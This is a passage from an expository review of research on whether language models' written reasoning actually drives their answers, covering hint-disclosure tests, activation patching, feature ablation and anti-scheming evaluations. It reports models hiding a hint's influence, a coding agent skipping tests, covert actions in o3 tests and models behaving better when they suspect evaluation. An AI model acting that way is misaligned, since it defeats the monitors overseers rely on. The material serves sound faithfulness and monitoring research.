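Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied this decomposition to the written reasoning of twelve language models. They had GPT-4 write an altered version of each question, for example changing "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the original question and supplied the reasoning for the altered one. To measure the direct effect, they did the opposite. For the two largest models, the effects on accuracy in percentage points were:

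| | ChatGPT: indirect / direct | GPT-4: indirect / direct |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 15.3 / 9.1 | 40.0 / 22.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 56.3 / 1.0 | 21.0 / 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 / 27.4 | 29.1 / 48.0 |

How much the answer depended on the written steps, rather than directly on the question, varied with the task and the model. On school maths, ChatGPT relied almost entirely on its steps, while GPT-4 relied more on the question. Paul and colleagues also report that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning, which they regard as a failure to reason faithfully.

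That judgement needs qualification. Reasoning about Neptune is off topic after a question about Vulcan, so a model is right to ignore it. Accuracy is also an awkward outcome for comparing models, because a model that starts at 93.5%, as GPT-4 did on StrategyQA, can fall further than one that starts at 69.2%. Both models are long out of date, and the study is now useful mainly for its method.

### Checklists that the model should follow

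In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had models write a rubric, checklist, query or execution trace before deciding. They chose tasks where a fixed rule gives the correct decision for any version of that structure, so they didn't have to decide what a sensible response would be. In chemistry grading, for instance, the model marks each rubric item true or false, and the grade is the weighted sum. If an experimenter flips an item, only one grade is correct.

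Write C for the rule, m and y for the model's own structure and decision, and m\* and y\* for the edited structure and the decision that follows it. The researchers report two scores:

F_ID = the share of cases in which y = C(m)

F_Strong = the share of cases in which y = C(m) and also y\* = C(m\*)

F_ID measures whether the model agrees with itself. That is only an association, since the structure and the decision could both come straight from the input. F_Strong also requires the decision to follow the edit. Somov and colleagues tested twelve models with public weights, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, without random sampling and with the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen models switched off. They put the average gap between the scores at about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. Averaging their published scores over all twelve models gives slightly different figures:

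| Task | Decision matches own structure (F_ID) | Decision matches edited structure | Matches both (F_Strong) | Gap between F_ID and F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| Checking claims against tables | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
| Predicting a program's output | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

The gap between F_ID and F_Strong overstates how often models bypass the structure. F_Strong requires two successes and F_ID only one, so ordinary mistakes alone can create a gap. A model that relied completely on the rubric but added it up correctly only 80% of the time, with independent errors, would score 80% on F_ID and 64% on F_Strong.

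Comparing the first two columns of percentages is fairer. In chemistry, the models matched an edited rubric nearly as often as their own, and on the table task they matched the edited query more often than their own. The evidence for a bypass comes from fact-checking and code, where the models could often work out the answer from the input. The contrast is clearest in Qwen3-235B, which matched its own execution trace 74% of the time and an edited one only 17% of the time, but matched its own and edited chemistry rubrics equally often, at 83%.

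The researchers also let a program apply the rule, so the model only had to copy the structure into a tool call. The gap then fell below three points in most of the combinations they tried. They infer that much of the original gap arose because the models had trouble applying the rule, though they think the stronger models did bypass the trace on the code task. Copying a checklist is so easy that we can learn little from this test about how a model makes decisions itself. The arrangement could still be useful in practice, because when software computes the decision from the checklist, the decision depends on the checklist by design.

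Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that fixed one. Somov and colleagues conclude that it is easier to disrupt a model through its structure than to correct it. But they could introduce errors only into structures the model had got right and fix errors only in those it had got wrong. They therefore tested corrections on items that were harder for the model, and that alone could explain some of the difference.

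One of their training experiments shows that a model can agree with its own reasoning more often without its answers depending more on that reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that followed edited structures. On fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own checklist rose from 72% to 93%, but F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%.

### A hint that changes the reasoning without appearing in it

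Swapping reasoning is especially useful when the trace never mentions an input that affected the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They sampled 100 answers in each condition and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the suggested answer's share by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that ended in the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

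They pasted the first sentence of that trace after the question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The suggested answer became more common as they added sentences, usually gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The model continued from the biased reasoning without immediately reversing it, even though it could no longer see the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly shifts many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider.

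The gradual rise is good evidence that a hint doesn't work through one decisive sentence. It doesn't measure how much of the hint's effect passed through the reasoning, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the suggested answer. Suppose the model picks B in 20% of runs without a hint. If an experimenter took one of the runs that ended in B and pasted its sentences back one by one, the share of B answers would typically climb from 20% towards 100% too. To estimate the indirect effect, the experimenter would have to draw hinted traces at random, whatever their answer, as in the deadline example.

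Another of their findings doesn't have this problem. Across their full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. The researchers controlled the hint, so the hint caused this difference, which fits the idea that models reconsider less when given a hint. But a word count can't show how much reconsidering less changed the answers.

### The résumé study

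Macar and colleagues also asked how much of a bias in hiring decisions passes through the reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and gave each résumé four names, stereotypically female or male and Black or White. They used eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, averaging 46.3% yes, and generated 500 traces for each pairing of résumé and name. The model almost never mentions ethnicity or gender in its reasoning on such tasks.

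The researchers grouped similar sentences into clusters and estimated each cluster's effect by sampling one new continuation from every sentence in every trace. For example, calling a candidate overqualified or mentioning strengths unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, pushed the model against an interview. Sentences that appeared more often for the Black woman than for the White man tended to push towards an interview, though the correlation was only 0.25. This is fairly direct evidence that some of the names' effect passed through the written reasoning, because the researchers set the names themselves and estimated the sentences' effects by resampling.

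Macar and colleagues used a regression to predict each decision from the name and from which kinds of sentence appeared in the reasoning. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The analysis did not involve inserting or removing sentences, and they state that it did not use resampling.

An invented example shows how an estimate of the share of an effect that passes through the text can be wrong. Suppose a model rejects a résumé 50% of the time under one name and 60% under another, and none of the name's effect passes through the written reasoning. Under both names, half the traces contain an early remark that the candidate is a weak match, which raises the rejection rate by 60 percentage points. The word "overqualified" has no effect on the decision, but it is 40 points more common after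 the weak-match remark and 20 points more common under the second name. An analyst who regressed the decision on the name and on "overqualified", but left out the early remark, would wrongly conclude that "overqualified" carried half of the name's effect.

The real regression included 16 kinds of sentence, which makes such a large omission less likely. But any influential difference in wording that the clusters missed could have the same effect as the early remark. The regression can also attribute part of the name's effect to sentences such as "Therefore, the answer is no" just because they state the decision. The 77.5% could be too high or too low, and is best read as the share of the bias that the wording can predict. To measure the mediated share, an experimenter could remove names and pronouns from the traces, then swap the traces between candidates.

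### Tests that check whether the trace mentions a cue

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known type of faithfulness test in 2023. The experimenter adds a cue to the prompt that suggests an answer, such as a professor's opinion, finds the questions on which the model switches to that answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue. This measures the cue's total effect and whether the model disclosed it. It can't show whether the answer depended on any reasoning step, because the experimenter doesn't change any of the steps.

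Recent estimates of how often models disclose a hint's influence vary widely. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) examined difficult science questions on which a hint had changed the answer. According to a panel of four leading language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested three small models without special training for long reasoning and found that at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint. With Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the share was as low as 65% on one dataset.

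Part of the variation in how often models mention a cue comes from the cue itself. Zaman and Srivastava used a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's formatting code, and black squares marking the suggested option. The small models almost never mentioned the last two. Some of the variation may also come from the judge model. Zaman and Srivastava found that theirs flagged only 31% of the traces that mentioned the cue, and that only 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned it. These errors nearly cancel in the overall rate, where a measured 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 23%, but they make any single label unreliable.

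A model that fails to mention the cue in one run may mention it in another. Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the cue, among those that gave the suggested answer. If c of n such traces mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. For one small model and the professor's opinion, it came close to 90% with 16 traces. They take this as a sign that the single traces were incomplete, not unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the cue at random in only 13% of its runs would also reach 89% with 16 traces, and a supervisor who read one of them would usually learn nothing about the cue.

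They reply that random mentions would have produced similar growth for every kind of cue, whereas the curves for the formatting code and the black squares stayed nearly flat in the small models. But random mentions could also produce flat curves if they were rare enough. If the model mentioned a cue in one run in a thousand, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be under 2%, which would look flat on a graph.

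Their mediation analysis is stronger evidence. They took hinted traces that didn't mention the cue and measured the direct and indirect effects on the probability of the suggested answer, using the formulas from the deadline example. For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the reasoning had carried some of the cue's influence without mentioning it. The direct effect was generally larger when the formatting code contained the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. For Qwen3-32B, however, the reasoning it wrote when the formatting code contained the answer made that answer less likely.

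Zaman and Srivastava conclude that these traces were not purely rationalisations, written to justify an answer the model had already chosen. Their analysis can't quite establish that. If the model chose B because of the hint and then wrote an argument for B, pasting that argument after the question without the hint would also make B more likely. The indirect effect shows that the text can influence the answer, but it doesn't show why the model wrote the text.

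### Must the action depend entirely on the text?

These tests depend on what faithfulness should require, which is disputed. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating chains of thought as explanations, and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought do this. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist answers an earlier form of this scepticism. Nostalgebraist interprets most tests as checking whether the answer is a function of the written reasoning alone. In the deadline example, that would mean that neither the deadline nor anything else in the prompt had a direct effect.

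Written reasoning can be accurate even if the answer doesn't depend on it. A model may work out an easy answer while reading the question, then write down how it did so and answer correctly without consulting what it wrote. Dependence on the text also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is accurate. A model could hide a message in its wording, so that the answer depends entirely on the text but not on the argument a reader sees there.

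nostalgebraist also doubts that the property is desirable, and gives a thought experiment. A machine takes over your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. It releases you just before you name the language most commonly spoken in Paris. "French" is true, but a test that rewards consistency with the preceding words would count it as unfaithful. Khanzadeh's audit, which counted an unchanged answer as a violation, has this flaw.

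nostalgebraist's original essay described Turpin and colleagues' experiment as one in which the reasoning stayed roughly constant while the answer changed. nostalgebraist later withdrew that description, but not the essay's main conclusions. The correction matters for mediation because if the cue changed the reasoning as well as the answer, its influence may have passed through the text. Zaman and Srivastava make the related argument that a short text can't list everything that affected a decision, and that leaving out a cue makes an explanation incomplete but doesn't make the rest of it false.

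A monitor that reads only a model's reasoning trace may miss information that reaches the answer without passing through the trace, so people who want to monitor models this way have reason to apply a stricter test. Jia and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful trace: it must contain enough information to determine the answer, the prompt must add almost nothing once the trace is known, and changing the trace must change the answer.

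An accurate record of how a model reached an easy answer could meet the first two conditions and fail the third, dependence, yet still be useful to a monitor. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al.) gives a reason to require dependence anyway: if reasoning doesn't change the answer, there is no strong reason to expect it to be faithful. A model that needs its written steps performs worse when it omits them or gets them wrong. If the model doesn't need them, an accurate record may become inaccurate after the next round of training, with no drop in performance to reveal the change. This is a good argument for preferring dependence, but it doesn't show that any particular trace is false.

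One of Jia and colleagues' results suggests that whether a model depends on its reasoning should be distinguished from whether it discloses a hint. They measured how much the answer's probabilities shifted when they blocked the model's access to its reasoning trace. The shift was smaller for Qwen3-8B, the model that acknowledged hints far more often. They treat this as a defect of the measure because they had taken acknowledgement as the standard of faithfulness. But Qwen3-8B could equally have disclosed the hint without needing its reasoning to use it.

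How much the dispute matters in practice depends on how hard the task is. A commenter on the post *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful* objects that in cue tests, models leave out reasoning so simple that they never needed to write it down, such as copying a professor's answer. Planning something complicated may take more steps than a model can carry out without writing. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that traces might contain enough information for monitoring, even if they don't contain everything.

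Whether the written reasoning reveals enough depends on what the monitor is for. In the deadline example, most of the deadline's effect passed through the reasoning, but that could be true even if the agent wrote "the change is trivial, so I will commit without running the tests" and never mentioned the release. A monitor that looks for untested commits would then catch the agent, but one that looks for agents cutting corners under time pressure would not.

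## Intervening on the model's internal activations

Nearly all the experiments so far changed words in the prompt or the trace. An experimenter who has a model's weights can also change its activations, the numbers it computes from those words, without changing the text. This allows tests of influences that an agent never writes down, such as an unstated suspicion that someone is testing it. It may also keep the agent from correcting the change, as it can when a text edit contradicts the rest of the context.

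### From words to activations

A language model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the small model Qwen3-4B. Each layer adds two things to it. The attention operation brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a small network, the MLP, processes the result. If hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector at position t after layer l, then, leaving out some rescaling,

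aₜ = hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + attention(h₁⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, …, hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ = aₜ + MLP(aₜ)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Activation patching copies some of these vectors from one run into another. For the coding agent, it would work like this:

1. Run the agent with "time is short" in its reasoning and record whether it skips the tests.
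2. Run it with "there is plenty of time" instead, and save the vectors at that sentence after one chosen layer.
3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite the vectors at "time is short" with the saved ones as the model computes that layer.
4. Let the agent continue, and compare its action with the one in step 1.

Step 3 is the intervention do(hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ = saved vector) at each position t in the sentence. The trace still contains "time is short", but from the next layer up the model computes with vectors from the other sentence. The two sentences need about the same number of tokens, which is one reason researchers often patch single words.

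### Lookup tasks with a predictable wrong answer

If a patch changes the action, the experimenter still has to find out whether the new content caused the change or the patch just disrupted the computation. To tell these apart, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses tasks in which each patch should produce one particular wrong answer.

The researchers wrote 250 puzzles about invented words. Each puzzle lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", names a starting word and asks the model to follow a chain of two to six relations. The model writes the word it reaches at each step and then its answer. For every step, the researchers also made a version of the puzzle in which one altered fact led to a different word. The original puzzle contained the facts needed to continue from that word, so the researchers knew what the final answer should be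 if the model used it.

They patched the vectors at the word the model had written, and counted a success only if the final answer was the predicted one. They used runs in which the model had originally answered correctly in the right format, 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and greedy decoding throughout. For comparison, they edited the written word itself, cut off the rest and let the model continue. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

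| Intervention | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Edit the written word | 88.2% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch the written word after layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position elsewhere | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

Patching the written word had a large and fairly specific effect. When the researchers patched in a word from an unrelated puzzle, the model gave that word as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases. Patching after layer 4 worked about as well as after layer 8, at 78.3%, but by layer 20 the effect had disappeared.

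The patch on the prompt fact is a positive control, an intervention that should work if the method does. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat its 83% as the most that patching can achieve, and say that patching the written step reaches about 96% of that maximum. However, dividing 76.9 by 83 gives about 93%, and the figure for layer 4 gives 94%. Either way, the model's answers depended heavily on the intermediate words it had written.

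Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller model, reached the predicted answer 54.8% of the time overall. Its rate fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's reasoning becomes narration as the task gets harder. But a model reaches the predicted answer only if it uses the patched word and gets every later lookup right, and Qwen3-1.7B had solved fewer than half the puzzles before any patching. Its rate was only 9 to 19 points higher when the word was changed in the text instead, so even then it reached the predicted answer on less than half of the six-step puzzles. Much of the fall could therefore come from mistakes in the later lookups.

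The six-step figure is probably also based on few puzzles. The 54.8% has a margin of error of 5.3 points, which implies about 340 patches in the 120 usable runs, or 2.8 steps per run. A balanced set would average four steps, so most of the smaller model's usable runs must have been short.

### Do text edits overstate dependence, or do patches understate it?

Text edits produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than activation patches on the same steps. In 111 cases only the text edit produced it, and in 14 only the patch did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how far the answer depends on the reasoning, and that users should treat the resulting scores as upper bounds. They suggest that the model may simply be rereading a transcript that the edit made inconsistent.

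The results fit the opposite explanation at least as well. A patch after layer 8 changes what layers 9 and above can read at that position. When the model writes the next step, its first eight layers still read vectors that come from the original word. The patched run therefore contains information from both words, and the original could sometimes determine the answer even if the answer depended entirely on what the model had written. With a patch before the first layer, every layer would read the replacement instead, and if the two words had the same number of tokens, the patch would be identical to editing the text. The methods therefore differ mostly in how many layers the experimenter changes.

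The positive control also suggests that patching misses some effects, even when it targets the fact that the puzzle depends on. Its rate of 83% is lower than the 88.2% for text edits. If 83% were the highest rate patching could reach, the adjusted rate for patched steps would be 93%, higher than the rate for text edits. This adjustment is rough because the control required the model to write the whole trace again, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

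The patching score could be too high, because patching a random position also produced the predicted answer in 11.3% of cases. Some of the successes may therefore not depend on the step's location. Subtracting these cases would leave a score of about 66%. There is no comparable figure for text edits placed at random.

The gap was widest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points with two steps and 6.6 with six. Since the patching score barely changed, text edits must have produced the predicted answer at least 95% of the time on two-step puzzles, which means the model nearly always continued from whatever word was written there. A supervisor who wants to know whether the answer depends on the written step can count this as dependence, even though the model found the word by reading it.

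Patching remains useful for finding where in the model the information travels. It doesn't fully remove the problem of contradictions, because a patched word still conflicts with the facts in the prompt. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also avoids text edits, but does so by adjusting the model's weights to make a step less likely.

### Reading a grid agent's state and steering its moves

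In the lookup puzzles, the intervention could target a written word. An agent's inclination towards one action is harder to locate, as Okcu and colleagues found with gpt-oss-20b, the agent that fetches a key and crosses a small grid. They intervened on both its text and its activations.

In the main text experiment, the researchers paired the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They kept the first 10%, 50% or 90% of that reasoning and then forced the model to choose a move. Across 396 such pairs, the move from the reasoning's original decision averaged a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning was kept, while the move from the prompt's original decision averaged 0.13 to 0.17. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the move in only 5.8% of cases.

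The result for late cuts is the most convincing. The forced move matched the reasoning in 68.9% of mismatched pairs and 98.5% of matched ones, so the prompt still had some influence. The early cuts are harder to explain. In ordinary runs, the agent's eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace, yet when that tenth was transplanted after the wrong prompt, the move's probability was about 0.6 or more. The sample may have contained many moves that the agent favours from the start. In decisions that ended in a move to the right, for instance, that move had a probability of 0.66 before any reasoning.

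The transplant also doesn't show which part of the reasoning the agent followed. Before the agent's preferred move stops changing, 68% of the sentences in a trace involve reading or reconstructing the map. The agent may therefore have switched moves because the transplanted trace placed it somewhere else on the grid, where the other move made sense.

For the activation experiments, Okcu and colleagues looked at the last 12 or so tokens of the reasoning before the forced choice. They first trained a readout to predict how decided the agent was. Their measure was

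decisiveness = 1 − H(π) / log 4,

where H(π) is the entropy of the probabilities of the four moves. It is 0 when all four are equally likely and 1 when the agent is certain. The readout's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values, compared with 0.644 for a prediction from the trace's length and 0.371 from the position in the trace.

They then tried to steer the agent by adding a vector associated with a particular move to the activations. The agent switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector of the same size. Copying a few dimensions from a donor run, one that favoured another move, never produced the intended switch. At the most effective layer, replacing all the activations in the window with those from the donor run changed the move in 25.0% of pairs and produced the donor run's move in 20.8%.

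Okcu and colleagues rightly conclude that decodable information need not give control over behaviour, but their comparison supports this less directly than it appears to. Decisiveness is the same whether the agent gives 70% probability to left or to right. A readout can therefore measure decisiveness accurately without identifying which move the agent favours, so its accuracy gives little reason to expect that editing the same activations can control the move. They also had no steering vector known to work on this model, so the 3.6% could reflect a poor choice of vector.

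The full replacement carried information about the move. If the changed moves had been spread evenly across the other three directions, the donor's move would have appeared in about 8% of pairs, not 20.8%. The sample may have been small, though, since 20.8% and 25.0% match five and six out of 24.

Text can affect the action only through activations, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the text controls the action and the activations don't. The transplants replaced long stretches of reasoning at every layer, while the activation edits changed 12 positions at one layer and left the rest of the original trace available to the model.

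The "belief-action gap" in the title of their paper is a separate, observational measure. The researchers used probes to estimate where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also fitted a function g that assigns a value to each state, based on the moves the agent actually made. The gap is the expected value of the best single move under the decoded beliefs minus that of the move the agent chose:

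R = maxₐ E[g(state after a)] − E[g(state after the chosen move)]

In a constructed example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so moving right leaves a gap of 1.48. Over 3,194 real decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the agent had to move without reasoning to 0.268 after reasoning. The decoded beliefs, however, became less precise. On states outside their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

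Reasoning therefore seems to do something other than improve the agent's beliefs about the grid. It is less clear how much reasoning makes the agent's moves more consistent with those beliefs. The researchers fitted separate value functions before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are not strictly on the same scale. The later function also predicted the agent's moves better (45.2% against 29.2% on new states), and a better fit could itself make the moves look more consistent.

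*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap between what a probe could decode and how the model behaved. A probe recovered the current depth of nested brackets from Gemma-2-9B's activations with 82% accuracy, yet the model solved none of the bracket puzzles when it wrote its own reasoning. The traces used for the tests spelled out intermediate steps, so the probe may have picked up the depth from the text.

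### Changing individual features

A full activation vector mixes many kinds of information. Researchers try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. One feature might be active whenever the text concerns deadlines. To remove that feature, researchers subtract its contribution from the vector and let the model continue running.

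In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave two old, small models school maths problems, either alone or after three worked examples with step-by-step solutions. They then tried to add the features of reasoning to the runs without examples by copying in 20 features from the runs with them. This usually raised the log probability of the correct answer in the model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the model with 70 million, it had no reliable effect and often did harm.

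Chen and colleagues ranked the features by how much they differed between the two runs, but in the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than the top-ranked ones. They infer that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Another possible explanation is that copying values across by feature number scrambled them, because each kind of prompt had its own separately trained dictionary, and feature 17 in one need not correspond to feature 17 in the other. The activations also came from the end of the prompt, so the experiment tests the effect of reading worked examples, not whether an answer depends on reasoning that the model wrote itself.

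Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoided the first problem by using a single dictionary. They recorded which features were active at the answer when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Then, in the direct run, they removed the features active in both cases and measured the drop in the answer's probability, across five models and four sets of questions.

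Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost none, even when the researchers matched the size of the total change. The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median drop in probability, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

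This demonstrates well that similar internal states don't guarantee a causal role, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers measured activations where the model gives its answer, and used only cases where it gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Suppose the coding agent decides to skip the tests with or without reasoning, and a feature for "skip" is active both times. Removing that feature would make skipping less likely, and the agent would count as faithful, even if its written reasoning had made no difference. Wang and colleagues found similar effects when they removed the features from the run with reasoning, which also fits this explanation.

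### Settling on an answer before the trace ends

If an agent has chosen its action halfway through the trace, the second half may seem to have no effect on that choice. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 671B and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each trace, they predicted the final answer in three ways: by applying a probe to the model's activations, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by asking another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had committed to an answer.

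On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early on, and the text monitor reached similar accuracy later. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step to the last. In one such trace, the model answers a question about the term "New World Order". It writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changes.

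On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy recall questions and 0.012 on the hard science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions, a much weaker contrast.

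The forced answers are the best evidence that the model could have stopped early, because they come from an intervention. A probe can be accurate at the first step just because the question is easy, since anyone who knows the right answer can usually predict what a strong model will say without seeing its activations. The text monitor could reply "N/A" when the text was not sufficient, to discourage it from working out the answer itself. Its lag therefore reflects what the trace had disclosed, not what a well-informed reader could have guessed.

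Boppana and colleagues also examined steps in which the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. These events were about half as common in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high (0.020 per step compared with 0.045), and the researchers conclude that they are genuine when they appear. But harder questions could both increase doubt in the text and lower the probe's confidence. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations on recall questions tended to follow shifts in confidence, while GPT-OSS's tended to precede them. The pattern also changed with the settings of the analysis.

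Scalena and colleagues, who found the sharp commitment boundary in reasoning about maths, logic and science, tested it by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and cut off everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95%. Altering half the numbers lowered these figures to 27% and 72%.

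They describe the text after the boundary as having little or no influence on the answer. But corrupting half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, which doesn't quite support that description. The later text as the model had written it rarely changed the answer, but different text in the same place sometimes could. The boundary's position also varied between models. It typically came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

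In Okcu and colleagues' grid, the same gpt-oss-20b settled on its move a median of 49% of the way through the trace. The forced choice usually settled before the model stated its move, by a median of 523 tokens in the 753 decisions where the researchers could find such a statement. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and it settled later in longer traces.

An early settling point shows that the agent would have taken the same action if someone had stopped it there, so the text after that point was not necessary for reaching the action in that run. The agent may still have been deliberating, however. Okcu and colleagues define the settling point as the start of the last stretch in which the preferred move stays the same, so by definition the preference does not change after it, whether or not the agent is still deliberating.

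Suppose the coding agent always plans to commit its change without testing, then rereads the change, and in one run out of ten notices a problem and runs the tests. In the other nine runs, the analyst will mark the plan as the moment of commitment and the rereading as having no effect, even though the rereading determined whether the agent ran the tests. In the tenth, the analyst will put the commitment later. The grid agent's preferences did sometimes change this late. When its eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the agent still had an 8.9% chance of switching at least once more.

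Text written after the choice can also affect what comes next. Scalena and colleagues warn that it may support follow-up turns, though they did not test agents or tool use. The grid agent could not carry its reasoning forward because it did not see its earlier moves or states. A coding agent often keeps its reasoning in context, where a remark such as "I should add a test for this later" could influence an action an hour later.

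### Good behaviour and the suspicion of a test

Developers test agents in invented scenarios, and agents sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test. If agents behave well because of that suspicion, the results are weak evidence of how they will behave in real use. Comparing runs with and without such remarks can't show whether the suspicion causes the good behavior, because an obviously artificial scenario may both prompt the remark and give the agent less reason to misbehave.

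In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the model's reasoning often referred to being evaluated, so the researchers changed the reasoning to see whether this affected its actions. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning showed awareness of evaluation and more common when it showed unawareness. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model suspecting a test.

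How much of the fall in covert actions the model's suspicion explains depends on what happens in runs where it would normally have written the remark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained model writes "this is probably a test" in half of its runs, and acts covertly in 0.1% of those and 0.7% of the others, for an overall rate of 0.4%. An experimenter replaces the remark with "this is a real deployment" and regenerates the rest. If covert actions rise to 0.7% in those runs, the suspicion explains almost none of the fall from 13%. If they rise to 13%, the overall rate becomes about 6.9%, and the suspicion explains about half of the fall. Either result would be causal evidence that the remark matters.

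Removing the remark also leaves the signs of a test in the prompt, and the model could go on responding to them without writing anything. To test for this, researchers look for a direction in the activations that represents the suspicion and subtract it while the agent works. A common way to find one is to take the average difference between two sets of prompts,

v = mean activation on test-like prompts − mean activation on ordinary prompts,

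and then to replace each activation h with h − αv, where α sets the strength.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. Suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness made misaligned behaviour more common in some tests. This is more informative than the model's remarks alone, because it suggests that something related to the model's suspicion of being tested influences its behaviour even when it doesn't mention that suspicion.

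To attribute such a change to the suspicion, an experimenter has to compare it with the effect of subtracting random directions of the same size, because any disturbance might weaken habits the model acquired in safety training. If misconduct rose from 2% to 8% with the chosen direction and from 2% to 6% with random ones, only two of the six percentage points would be specific to the chosen direction. In the grid experiment, the apparent effect of steering disappeared after the same comparison.

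Comparing v with a random direction doesn't show that v represents only the agent's suspicion that it is being tested. Safety tests tend to involve threats, secrets and ethical conflicts as well as signs of artificiality, so v may encode all of these. Subtracting v could make the agent behave worse by removing information about the danger from its activations, whether or not the agent believes the danger is real. An experimenter could separate the two effects by building v from prompts that vary the signs of a test but keep the danger the same.

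## Deciding whether a step caused one particular action

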